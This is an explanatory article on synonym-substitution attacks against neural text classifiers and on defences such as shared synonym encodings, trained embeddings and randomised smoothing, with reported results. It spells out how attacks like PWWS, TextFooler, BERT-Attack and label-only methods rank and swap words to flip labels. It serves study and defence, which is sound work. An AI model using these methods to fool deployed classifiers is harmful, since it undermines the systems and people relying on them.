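# Embedding smoothing and word dropout as defences for text classifiers against synonym attacks

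## How synonym attacks work and what cleaning the input means

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news item. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a synonym attack can often make them change their answer. The attacker swaps a few words of a text for near-synonyms, so a human reader would still put the text in the same category.

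Embedding smoothing and word dropout are two families of defence against synonym attacks. Embedding smoothing replaces the list of numbers (the vector) that represents a word in the model with an average, a shared vector or a randomly perturbed one, so that near-synonyms give the network similar input. Word dropout removes or masks whole words at random, so that the classification cannot depend on any single word. A defence that alters a text or its word vectors just before classification to undo an attack is a form of input sanitisation, or cleaning the input.

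### From words to a class score

A neural network computes with numbers, so the classifier first looks up each word in a table to get its embedding, a vector that usually holds a few hundred values. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used vectors of 200 numbers for two of the networks they attacked. In the notation of *S-GBT* (2026), a sentence of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ becomes a sequence of vectors $v_{w_1}, \dots, v_{w_N}$, from which the network estimates the probability $p(y \mid v_x)$ of each class $y$. The last layer typically produces one raw number per class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

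Near-synonyms have separate rows in the embedding table. Ordinary training does not force their vectors to be close, or the network to treat close vectors alike. Rare words are a particular risk because few training examples contain them. Attacks seem to exploit this. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that they could recognise attacked texts by the difference in frequency between the original words and their replacements.

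### A greedy attack in two steps

An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by shifting every pixel by an invisible amount, but a slightly shifted word vector usually corresponds to no word, so an attacker working on text has to choose among real words. If each word of a 40-word text has 50 possible substitutes, there are $51^{40}$ versions of the text, or about $10^{68}$. A greedy attack avoids searching them all by handling one word at a time without revising earlier choices. With $K$ substitutes per word and $L$ words, the search grows only in proportion to $K \times L$ (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021, *Searching for an Effective Defender*). In the example, that means about 2,000 queries to the model.

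*Word-Level Adversarial Defense Layer for Robust Natural Language Classification*, by Erkul, Canevascini and colleagues, gives a short example. The classifier was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, trained on film reviews. One review praises a comedy about an Australian bowling club and ends with the remark that the car parking dilemma "was well scripted". The model rated the review positive with 98% confidence. The attack replaced a single word, changing "well" to "swell", and the model then rated the review negative with 80% confidence.

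The attack was PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Its first step ranks the words. The algorithm overwrites each word in turn with a marker for "unknown" and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. That fall is the word's saliency, $S_i$. It also tries every available synonym of the word and keeps the one that lowers the probability most, by an amount $\Delta P_i$. For "well" in the bowling-club review, the best synonym took the positive class from 0.98 to 0.20, so $\Delta P$ was 0.78. The word's priority is the product of the two, with the saliencies first passed through softmax:

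$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

In the second step, the algorithm goes down the ranked list, replacing each word with its best substitute until the label changes. Here one swap changed the label. If the label had stayed positive, the algorithm would have kept "swell" in place and moved on to the next word.

A synonym attack's success depends heavily on ranking the words to find the few that determine the classifier's decision. Jin and colleagues ran their own attack, TextFooler, against BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that users adapt to a task by further training. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they picked the words at random and changed the same share of each text, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On news items, accuracy fell to 12.5% with ranked words and 80.8% with random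 ones. The attack's dependence on a few words is one reason to expect that a model trained or run with words missing might resist it better.

### Where the substitutes come from

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by meaning. It replaces names of people and places with other names of the same type. WordNet is reliable about which words can be synonyms, but PWWS does not check which sense fits the sentence. WordNet lists "swell" beside the verb "well", as in tears that well up, which is probably how the word got into the review. In another example from Erkul and colleagues, card issuers about to "raise your rates" become issuers about to "kindle your rates". Ren and colleagues found that PWWS still cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Random synonym swaps reduced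 accuracy only to 45.36%, even though they replaced 22.01% of the words.

TextFooler finds candidate synonyms by comparing word vectors. Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to synonyms because they place words that occur in the same contexts close together, including opposites such as "good" and "bad". Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. For each word, they took up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way). They kept only candidates that had the same part of speech and left the whole sentence similar enough, as measured by a separate model. TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's score. If any remaining candidate for a word flips the label, it uses the one closest in meaning. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that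 lowers the score most and moves to the next word. In one published example, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances".

The third source of substitutes is a language model. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words, to attack classifiers built on BERT. It ranks the words in a text by masking each one in turn. To find substitutes, it leaves the sentence whole and takes the words to which BERT assigns the highest probability at the chosen position. It keeps the original word visible because, with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The suggestions suit their context better than thesaurus entries do, but BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, it reduced accuracy to 11.4%,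 compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words (4.4% compared with 6.1%) and needed fewer queries per text (454 compared with 1,134).

The source of the attacker's synonyms matters to a defender because many defences depend on their own list of words to treat as interchangeable, and the attacker may use a different one. In their benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues deliberately built the two sides' synonym sets from different word vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's set also occurred in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's set covered 73% of the defender's synonyms. BERT-Attack has no fixed list to match, because its candidates change with the sentence. Whether the substitutes keep the meaning is a separate dispute.

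### Counting the damage

Papers in this field report four numbers, and an invented test set of 100 texts shows how they fit together.

Suppose the classifier labels 90 of the 100 texts correctly without an attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attacker skips the 10 texts that are already misclassified and tries to flip the other 90. The attacker succeeds with 72, so the attack success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%. The classifier still labels 18 of the 100 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 18%. If the 72 successes took 250 queries each and the 18 failures took 500 each, the average query count over all 90 attempts is 300.

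Papers report attack results in slightly different ways, which can mislead readers. Li and colleagues define the query count as the attacker's average number of queries to the model, which would be 300 here. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) counts queries per successful attack, which would give 250. *CERT-ED* (2024) has a third outcome besides success and failure, a timeout after 600 seconds. Counting timeouts as failed attacks could make a defence look stronger merely because it is slow.

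Query counts matter because queries cost money, and an account that sends hundreds of near-identical texts may attract the operator's attention. This gives a classifier less protection when the attacker finds effective substitutions beforehand. Enhos and colleagues collected substitutions that had previously changed the classification of film reviews, scored them and stored them in a dictionary. Their attack then needed 27.49 queries on average and succeeded in 99.70% of cases.

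All of these numbers also depend on the limits that a study puts on the attacker. The benchmark by Li and colleagues allowed at most 50 substitutes per word, capped the share of changed words at 30% for news items and 10% for IMDB reviews, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. Under these limits, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy on the news items to 19.1%, compared with 12.5% in the original TextFooler paper. Figures from two papers are therefore seldom comparable unless the limits match.

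Three datasets recur throughout the literature:

| Dataset | Task | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews, positive or negative | a little over 200 words |
| AG News | news items in four topics | about 43 words |
| SST-2 | single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | about 20 words |

The SST-2 figure is an estimate based on MR, which averages 20 words. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) describes the two datasets as similar. Ren and colleagues report much higher averages, 325.6 words for IMDB and 278.6 for AG News, presumably because they counted differently.

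Text length affects results, because a long review gives the attacker more places to try. In the 2021 benchmark, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 10.3% on IMDB, about half its accuracy under the same attack on AG News, even though the attacker could change a much smaller share of each IMDB text. Short texts are also vulnerable. On SST-2, Wang and Lin found that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 91.54% to 6.59%, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same general kind, ended at 7.80% and 8.57%. The task may matter as much as the length. Ren and colleagues noted that their attack did less damage on tasks with more than two classes.

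### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows

PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack all need the classifier's scores, because they rank words by small changes in probability. *TextHacker* (2022) distinguishes these score-based attackers from white-box attackers, who have full access to the model, and from label-only ("hard-label") attackers, who see only the predicted class. The label-only case is the realistic one for many commercial services, which return a label without a confidence score.

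A label-only attack has no scores for ranking possible swaps. The method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore starts by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label flips or 30% of the text has changed. It then works back from a successful version towards the original, reducing the number of changes while keeping the label wrong.

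*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that label-only attacks are weaker than other attacks. With 50 queries per text, label-only attacks flipped BERT's answer on 90.66% of MR sentences, while TextFooler flipped 13.69% because it uses some of its queries to rank words. But the older label-only methods changed between 22% and 31% of the words at that query limit. The paper's new method, which keeps track of the positions that have flipped the label before, changed 14%. It also succeeded on 71.68% of MR sentences against a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though there it had to change about a fifth of the words. These models are older now, but the result shows that the problem was not confined to BERT and its relatives.

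What the attacker knows about the defence matters as much as what the model reveals. The easiest way to test a defence is to generate attack texts once, against an undefended model, and feed them to the defended one. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed that this test can be badly misleading. They used TextFooler to build attack texts against a BERT classifier on SST-2, which got 5.66% of them right. They then retrained the model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the two copies scored 45.36% and 45.80% on the old attack texts. When they ran TextFooler afresh against each copy, accuracy fell to 3.46% and 2.97%, which showed that changing the seed had given no real protection.

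So a credible test has to run the attack against the defended model itself. Even that is not yet an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. Take a defence that classifies many altered copies of a text and returns the share of votes for each class. Li and colleagues observed that these shares often sit close to 0 or 1. A score-based attack then finds no substitute that lowers the score, and it gives up on the word. An attacker who knew about the vote would switch to a label-only method, or would look for some other signal. (The word "adaptive" in the subtitle of Enhos and colleagues' paper means something else, a scoring rule that adjusts to past successes.)

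### Where a defence can act

Some defences change only how the model learns. The layer that Erkul and colleagues propose masks each word of a training text with a probability of 0.1, and swaps each remaining word for a WordNet synonym with a probability of 0.25. The layer is removed after training, so the model receives new texts unchanged. Similarly, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace a word's embedding during training with random blends of its own vector and those of its synonyms. Adversarial training, the main alternative to the defences discussed here, also works at this stage, by training the model on attacked examples.

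Other defences act when a text arrives for classification, which is input sanitisation in the strict sense. In *RMLM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this stage. Their framework first swaps words for synonyms at random, to break up the attacker's pattern, and then corrects the context. Enhos and colleagues derive a defence from their own attack. It treats every text as attacked and reverses the substitutions that its dictionary marks as most harmful. In principle, a step like this can be added to a model without retraining it, but it adds computation to every query and alters unattacked texts as well as attacked ones. Many methods act during both training and classification, because a model handles masked or merged words better if it was trained on them.

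Detection, by contrast, flags a text as suspicious, and someone then has to decide whether to reject it, send it to a person or let it through. Mozes and colleagues built a detector on the frequency differences they had found, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 91.4% on SST-2 and IMDB. Sanitisation instead returns a label for every text, attacked or not. The two approaches can use nearly the same methods. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) decides whether an attack has taken place by using random synonym swaps and a vote, which other work uses to choose the label.

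The names of these defences vary from paper to paper and are a poor guide to what a method does. *Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks* (Alshemali and Kalita, 2020) uses "generalization" for a defence that averages the vectors of synonyms. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses "adversarial purification" for cleaning the text before classification, while *MaskPure* (2024), which relies on masking, uses "stochastic purification". *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses "purification" for rewriting by a large language model. "Adversarial word dropout" is an even looser term. It can mean any random removal of words to protect against attacks or, more narrowly, deliberately dropping the words whose loss hurts the model most.

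## Replacing a word's vector with one shared by its synonyms

A synonym attack succeeds only if the substitute changes the numbers that enter the network. If "well" and "swell" had the same vector, the classifier of the bowling-club review would have received the same input before and after the attack, and its answer could not have changed. Let $E$ be the step that turns words into shared vectors and $g$ the network that follows it, so the whole classifier is $f(x) = g(E(x))$. If $E(x') = E(x)$, then $f(x') = f(x)$. This holds regardless of the size or weaknesses of $g$, how the attacker searches for substitutes, or how many words they swap, provided each substitute has the same vector as the word it replaces.

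Giving synonyms a shared vector guarantees that swapping one for another won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If every English word had the same vector, no synonym attack would work, but the network couldn't tell praise from complaint. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) called the two competing aims stability (all variants of a text get the same code) and fidelity (different texts keep different codes). They studied misspellings, and let the attacker make one small typing error in every word. An SST-2 sentence then has about $10^{97}$ variants on average, too many to test one by one. But for roughly two thirds of the sentences, all the variants had the same code, so running the classifier once gave the answer for all of them.

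BERT's clean accuracy averaged 86.2% over six tasks, but a fairly limited attack cut its accuracy to 6.6%. Jones and colleagues then gave the same code to any two words that share a possible misspelling, and so to whole chains of such words. Clean accuracy fell sharply, to 72.7%, but the classifier got 70.0% of texts right on every allowed variant. A finer grouping raised these figures to 76.1% and 71.3%. Jones and colleagues wrote that their framework extends easily to synonyms.

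### Averaging over WordNet synonyms

The defence by Alshemali and Kalita acts when a text arrives and leaves the trained network as it is. It starts by looking for the words with the most influence on the answer. For each word in turn, it inserts, deletes or changes a letter so that the result is no longer in the model's vocabulary, and records how far the prediction moves. It keeps the five words with the largest effect, because five gave the best results in the experiments. Next it looks up each of these words in WordNet and collects the synonyms from all of the word's senses, passing over words that have none. It then makes five copies of the text. In each copy, it replaces the vector of one influential word with the mean of its synonyms' vectors:

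$$E(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E(s_i)$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the synonyms of $w$. The network classifies the five copies, and the method outputs the most common label. Ranking the words makes the method slow. For an IMDB review of 262 words, the average length that Alshemali and Kalita give, the classifier runs 263 times to rank the words and five more times to classify the copies.

An example with invented numbers shows when the averaging works. Suppose that "funny" has the vector (6, 1), "amusing" (3, 4) and "comical" (0, 1), and that each is a synonym of the other two. An attacker who swaps "funny" for "comical" moves the input by 6 units. If the average included the word itself, all three words would get the same vector, (3, 2), and the swap would have no effect.

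Two words with different synonym sets have different means, barring a coincidence. Suppose "comical" has one more synonym, "laughable" at (−5, 2), which is not in the set for "funny". The mean for "comical" is now (1, 2), while the mean for "funny" stays at (3, 2), so swapping the words still moves the input by 2 units.

WordNet's sets often differ in this way because a word collects synonyms from senses that its neighbours lack. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give the example of "I highly recommend it", where the only WordNet synonym of "recommend" is "commend", but a second sense of the word adds "urge" and "advocate". A defence that averages over all senses therefore pulls the vector towards meanings the word does not have in that sentence. Keeping only the right sense would not be safe either, because PWWS also takes substitutes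 from other senses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS substitutions in news items and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

There is also a problem in the formula itself, which has no term for the original word. If "funny" and "amusing" are each other's only synonym, "funny" gets (3, 4) and "amusing" gets (6, 1). The two words have merely exchanged vectors, and a swap moves the input exactly as far as before, in the opposite direction. Larger groups fare better. For $n$ words that are all synonyms of one another, the gap between the means of words $a$ and $b$ is

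$$\bar{v}_a - \bar{v}_b = \frac{v_b - v_a}{n-1}$$

so the distance shrinks by a factor equal to the number of synonyms that each word has. Alshemali and Kalita found 2.15 synonyms per influential word on average. Even with perfectly matching sets, then, their formula would typically leave about half of the original gap.

The vote has its own weakness, because each copy smooths only one word and keeps all the attacker's other substitutions. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, PWWS changed the equivalent of about ten words in an average IMDB review, so each of the five copies would still contain at least nine of the substitutes.

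### The tests on 1,280 texts

Given these weaknesses, the reported results are surprisingly good. Alshemali and Kalita drew 1,280 test texts at random from IMDB and another 1,280 from AG News. They used PWWS and an earlier genetic attack, which combines and mutates altered versions of a text until one changes the label. They tested neural networks and two older methods, a support vector machine and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and then with the defence.

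| Classifier | Texts | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 76.50 → 80.00 | 35.00 → 74.20 | 24.60 → 68.00 |
| Bi-LSTM | IMDB | 73.44 → 78.90 | 23.50 → 72.70 | 5.07 → 67.20 |
| Support vector machine | IMDB | 88.28 → 92.35 | 60.00 → 76.10 | 55.00 → 74.15 |
| XGBoost | IMDB | 85.15 → 89.93 | 49.61 → 70.00 | 40.94 → 66.41 |
| BERT | AG News | 65.56 → 68.00 | 35.00 → 58.60 | 30.00 → 59.61 |

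Most defences lower clean accuracy, so the Bi-LSTM's gain of 5.46 points is unusual. All the differences were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the undefended networks were weak. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, report 88.2% for a Bi-LSTM on IMDB and 94.6% for BERT on AG News, almost 30 points more than the BERT in the table. A vote among slightly altered copies may well correct some errors of a badly fitted model without helping a good one. The support vector machine started from a respectable 88.28%, but its defended score of 92.35% would put it level with the BERT that Wang and colleagues trained on IMDB (92.3%), which is hard to believe without a replication.

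A more serious problem with the figures under attack is that Alshemali and Kalita describe no attack that queried the defended classifier. They turned the 1,280 texts into attack texts and report accuracy on them with and without the defence, which is the kind of test that Si and colleagues found misleading. Since the attacks stop once the label flips, the finished texts probably lie just beyond the boundary between two classes. Changing one influential word can be enough to bring such a text back, which would explain how a defence that leaves nine of ten substitutes in place can restore so many labels. An attacker who ran PWWS against the defended classifier would keep swapping words until most of the five copies were misclassified. The rise from 5.07% to 67.20% therefore measures only how well the defence repairs old attack texts.

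The defence also had an advantage against PWWS because both use WordNet. Alshemali and Kalita suggest this is why the neural networks on IMDB gained more against PWWS than against the genetic attack, which uses neighbouring word vectors. But all the defended IMDB classifiers still scored lower under PWWS than under the genetic attack, and the larger gains may only reflect the greater damage PWWS did before the defence was added.

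### One code for each cluster of synonyms

Wang and colleagues avoid both the mismatched means and the one-word copies by fixing the shared representation before training. Their Synonym Encoding Method divides the vocabulary into clusters and uses one word from each cluster as its code. An encoder in front of the network replaces words with these codes, both in training and at prediction time. The network's design and training procedure stay the same. Because the encoder replaces every word that has a code, it removes any number of substitutions, as long as each one swaps a word for another in the same cluster.

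The clusters come from distances between word vectors. In the widely used GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive", so Wang and colleagues use adjusted vectors of the kind that TextFooler relies on. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusted word vectors by pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

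The clustering rule goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5. If any of these neighbours has a code, the word gets the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code. Every neighbour still without a code then gets the same code as the word.

Suppose that "superb", "great", "good" and "decent" lie on a line at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so that each word is a neighbour only of the words next to it. If "good" is the most frequent of the four, it becomes a code, and its neighbours "great" and "decent" are assigned that code. When the method reaches "superb", its neighbour "great" already has the code "good", so "superb" gets the same code. The network then receives both "a superb film" and "a decent film" as "a good film", although "superb" and "decent"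 are more than twice the permitted distance apart.

The result depends on the order in which the rule processes words. If it started with "superb" and went on to "decent", "superb" would share a code with "great", and "decent" would share one with "good". The attacker could then still swap "great" for "good", because these close neighbours would have different codes. On IMDB, Wang and colleagues found that a random order gave much less protection than ordering by frequency, though still more than ordinary or adversarial training. Sorting only the 5,000 most frequent words was enough for most of the benefit in the convolutional and recurrent networks, and BERT needed only 400. When they increased the distance, accuracy under attack rose up to 0.5 and then declined as the clusters began to include words with other meanings.

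For the main test, Wang and colleagues took 200 correctly classified texts for each model and dataset and attacked the defended models directly, which makes this a better test than the one of embedding averaging. On IMDB, the encoding raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 1.8% to 76.1% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. With the encoding, BERT's accuracy was 89.3% under each of three attacks and 89.5% without an attack. This small difference suggests that the encoder cancelled nearly all the substitutions available to the attacker. All the synonym sets came from the same adjusted vectors, and the attacker could use only a word's four nearest neighbours.

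In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, three members of the same team (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) later allowed the attacker eight neighbours instead of four and used 1,000 random test texts per dataset. The table compares the two tests on IMDB.

| Model and test | Clean, undefended | Clean, encoded | PWWS, undefended | PWWS, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, four neighbours | 88.2% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 76.1% |
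| Bi-LSTM, eight neighbours | 89.1% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 61.9% |
| BERT, four neighbours | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| BERT, eight neighbours | 92.4% | 89.9% | 16.6% | 72.3% |

The encoding still helped a great deal, but the defended models lost 14 to 17 points when the attacker's options changed modestly. More distant neighbours are probably more likely to fall into another cluster, as "great" and "good" did in the second ordering.

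Erkul and colleagues at ETH Zurich got much worse results in a replication. They attacked the first 200 texts of each test set and averaged the results over their attacks. The Synonym Encoding Method lowered accuracy under attack in five of six cases compared with undefended models. The largest drop was 14.1 points, for a convolutional network on AG News, and the only gain was 2 points, for the same kind of network on IMDB. Attackers also needed fewer queries, about 100 fewer per text with PWWS. Clean accuracy on IMDB fell by 2 to 3 points.

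The replication differed from the original in ways that could explain much of its poor results. Erkul and colleagues used 50-dimensional GloVe vectors with a distance limit of 3.1, and they do not mention counter-fitting. Without it, clusters would tend to contain words with opposite meanings. They also cut the vocabulary from 400,000 words to the 50,000 most frequent in each dataset, and they blame this cut for the poor results because it left the models exposed to rarer substitutes. Their attackers drew on WordNet and a language model as well as word vectors, so many substitutes would have fallen outside the clusters anyway. The replication is weak evidence against the method as Wang and colleagues built it, but it shows how much the protection depends on good vectors, a full vocabulary and an attacker whose synonym set resembles the defender's.

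### What merging loses

Once two words have the same code, no later layer can distinguish them. This matters little for "pricey" and "costly", but more for "superb" and "decent", which differ in strength. A classifier can separate positive from negative reviews without that difference, but it needs it to predict star ratings.

Yang and colleagues also tested the encoding on Yelp-5, a set of reviews with five possible star ratings. It lowered their recurrent network's clean accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 2.3 on IMDB, but BERT's loss was smaller on Yelp-5 (2.0) than on IMDB (2.5). The datasets differed far more in how well the encoding protected against attack. Under PWWS, the encoded recurrent network was 61.9% accurate on IMDB but only 35.5% accurate on Yelp-5, where its clean accuracy was 61.9%. With five labels, a text often lies close to a neighbouring rating, so a few swaps between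 clusters may be enough to change the predicted rating.

Merging opposites would do more harm, since a complaint that a restaurant is expensive would become identical to praise for an inexpensive one. Counter-fitting seems to prevent this quite well. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had changed in news items and found no WordNet antonyms among them, but also few synonyms. On average, 1.23 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in any sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and 27.22 were neither. WordNet is a strict standard, and the Synonym Encoding Method considers only ten neighbours within a fixed distance, so its clusters should contain a larger share of synonyms. Still, Mrkšić and colleagues list "London" and "BBC" among the five nearest neighbours of "British" after counter-fitting, and a news classifier may need to distinguish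 those words.

Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that merging synonyms' vectors erases differences in meaning. They replaced 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary words from the dictionary and found that an ordinary convolutional network lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. This is reassuring for news classification, where many words in a text indicate its topic, but it is much weaker evidence about a one-sentence review whose verdict depends on a single adjective.

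Words with several meanings are also a problem, because a code can put each word in only one cluster. Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two synonym sets with related but different meanings. The Synonym Encoding Method assigns it to one set and loses its connection to the other, so an attacker can still replace it with a word from the second set.

### Training synonyms to lie close together

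Yang and colleagues therefore keep a separate vector for every word and train the vectors so that synonyms end up close together. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning, adds a second term to the usual training loss. For a word $w$ with synonym set $S(w)$ and a random sample $N$ of other words, the added term is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w' \in S(w)} d(w, w') - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde{w} \in N} \min\big(d(w, \tilde{w}), \alpha\big) + \alpha$$

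where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. Lowering the first sum pulls synonyms towards the word, and the second sum rewards distance from unrelated words until they are $\alpha$ away. The second sum is necessary because of words with several meanings. With $\alpha = 0$, training only pulls, and a word like "substantial" draws its two synonym sets together, which in turn draw in others. Clean accuracy was lowest at that setting. Yang and colleagues chose an $\alpha$ of 0.7 times the average distance between words before training.

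After training, the vector for "substantial" lay on average 0.0004 from those of the words in one of its synonym sets, 3.85 from those in the other and 6.69 from those in an unrelated set. The vectors in the first set are almost identical to that of "substantial", so it would be hard for a network to recover differences in strength between those words. The vectors in the second set moved closer to it without becoming identical, which is impossible in a system of fixed codes. But this loses the strict guarantee that shared vectors give, because a small difference between two vectors can still change the network's answer.

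The looser approach worked better. On IMDB under PWWS, BERT kept 81.2% accuracy with trained embeddings, compared with 72.3% with the Synonym Encoding Method, and its clean accuracy was also higher, at 91.3% compared with 89.9%. On Yelp-5 under PWWS, the recurrent network kept 57.5% instead of 35.5%, with a clean accuracy of 61.9% under both methods. Much of the protection seems to come from the vectors themselves. Yang and colleagues froze the vectors they had trained with a convolutional network and trained a recurrent network on top in the ordinary way. It scored 80.2% under PWWS, while the same network on frozen GloVe vectors scored 1.9%.

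BERT needed an extra step because it splits rare words into pieces, so a rare word has no single vector from which to measure its distance to other words. Yang and colleagues extended its vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734 to cover the dataset's 50,000 most frequent words. When they covered only 30,000 words, accuracy under PWWS fell from 81.2% to 64.7%. The training added only about 13 minutes to the 371 that BERT needed for one pass through a large collection of questions and answers.

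These results share a favourable condition with the earlier ones, since the attacker chose from the same kind of synonym set that the defender had trained on. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has the attacker's synonym set. They leave the vectors alone and limit how strongly the network can react to them. For each output $i$ and each input number $j$, they compute an upper bound $M_{ij}$ on how fast the output can change with the input. If a swap moves the input numbers by $\delta_j$, then

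$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Merging synonyms sets $\delta$ to zero, and trained embeddings make it small. Bouri and Saoud instead add a penalty on $M$ to the training loss. On IMDB, their convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 90.2%, slightly above the undefended network's 89.7%, and an accuracy of 76.3% under the PWWS attack. *S-GBT* extends the method with a second bound on how quickly the network's sensitivity changes.

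Both papers compare their results with figures for the Synonym Encoding Method that are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2022, but neither includes the trained embeddings from the same study. Those embeddings reached 81.1% under PWWS on the convolutional network, more than the 76.3% of Bouri and Saoud. The *S-GBT* accuracies under attack are not directly comparable because they count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. For the convolutional network on IMDB, the paper reports 80.3% under PWWS and a clean accuracy of 79.4%. Together these give an accuracy under attack of about 64% of all texts, close to the 62.2% of the Synonym Encoding Method. For the Bi-LSTM, the converted figure is about 76%, compared with 61.9% for the Synonym Encoding Method and 79.0% for the trained embeddings.

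## Adding random noise or sampled synonyms to word vectors

Bouri and Saoud use a penalty to limit how strongly a network reacts to its input. Training on noisy input can have a similar effect. The network receives each word at many slightly different positions, always with the same correct label, until it gives the same answer throughout the region around the word. Many of these methods also add noise at prediction time, classifying several randomly altered copies of a text and combining the answers.

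The approach comes from image classification, where researchers call it randomised smoothing. Let $f$ be an ordinary classifier, and let $z$ be noise whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y P[f(x+z) = y]$$

A tiny change to $x$ can flip $f$'s answer. But as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, $g$ depends on a whole cloud of points around $x$, which a small shift hardly changes. Suppose $f$ labels 90% of the cloud around a review as positive. If an attacker moves the review by $0.2\sigma$, $f$ still labels at least 86% of the new cloud as positive. A move of $2\sigma$ can reduce that share to 24%, which flips the majority. The noise therefore has to be about as large as the changes it is meant to protect against.

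Noisy word vectors rarely correspond to real words, and methods for text differ mainly in the region from which they draw them.

### Mixing a word with its synonyms

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, the method of Zhou and colleagues, stays among the synonyms. For a word $w$, it takes the set $S(w)$ of the word and its synonyms and draws a random weighted average of their vectors:

$$\nu(w) = \sum_{j \in S(w)} \beta_j v_j, \qquad (\beta_1, \dots, \beta_m) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m)$$

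The Dirichlet distribution produces random non-negative weights that add up to one. The parameters $\alpha_j$ control how evenly the weight is spread across the words. With $\alpha$ close to 0, one word gets nearly all the weight, as in an ordinary synonym swap. With a very large $\alpha$, the result is the plain average. With $\alpha = 1$ for every word, all possible sets of weights are equally likely. An earlier version of the work, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), defines a word's synonyms as its eight nearest neighbours in GloVe space after counter-fitting.

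The invented vectors from the averaging example can show one draw. "Funny" was at (6, 1), "amusing" at (3, 4) and "comical" at (0, 1). For $\alpha = 1$, we can draw three random numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total. If the numbers are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network receives

$$0.5\,(6,1) + 0.3\,(3,4) + 0.2\,(0,1) = (3.9,\ 1.9)$$

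in place of "funny". The next draw gives another point in the triangle between the three words. If all three have the same synonym set, an attacker who swaps "funny" for "comical" achieves nothing, because the mixtures still come from the same triangle with the same probabilities.

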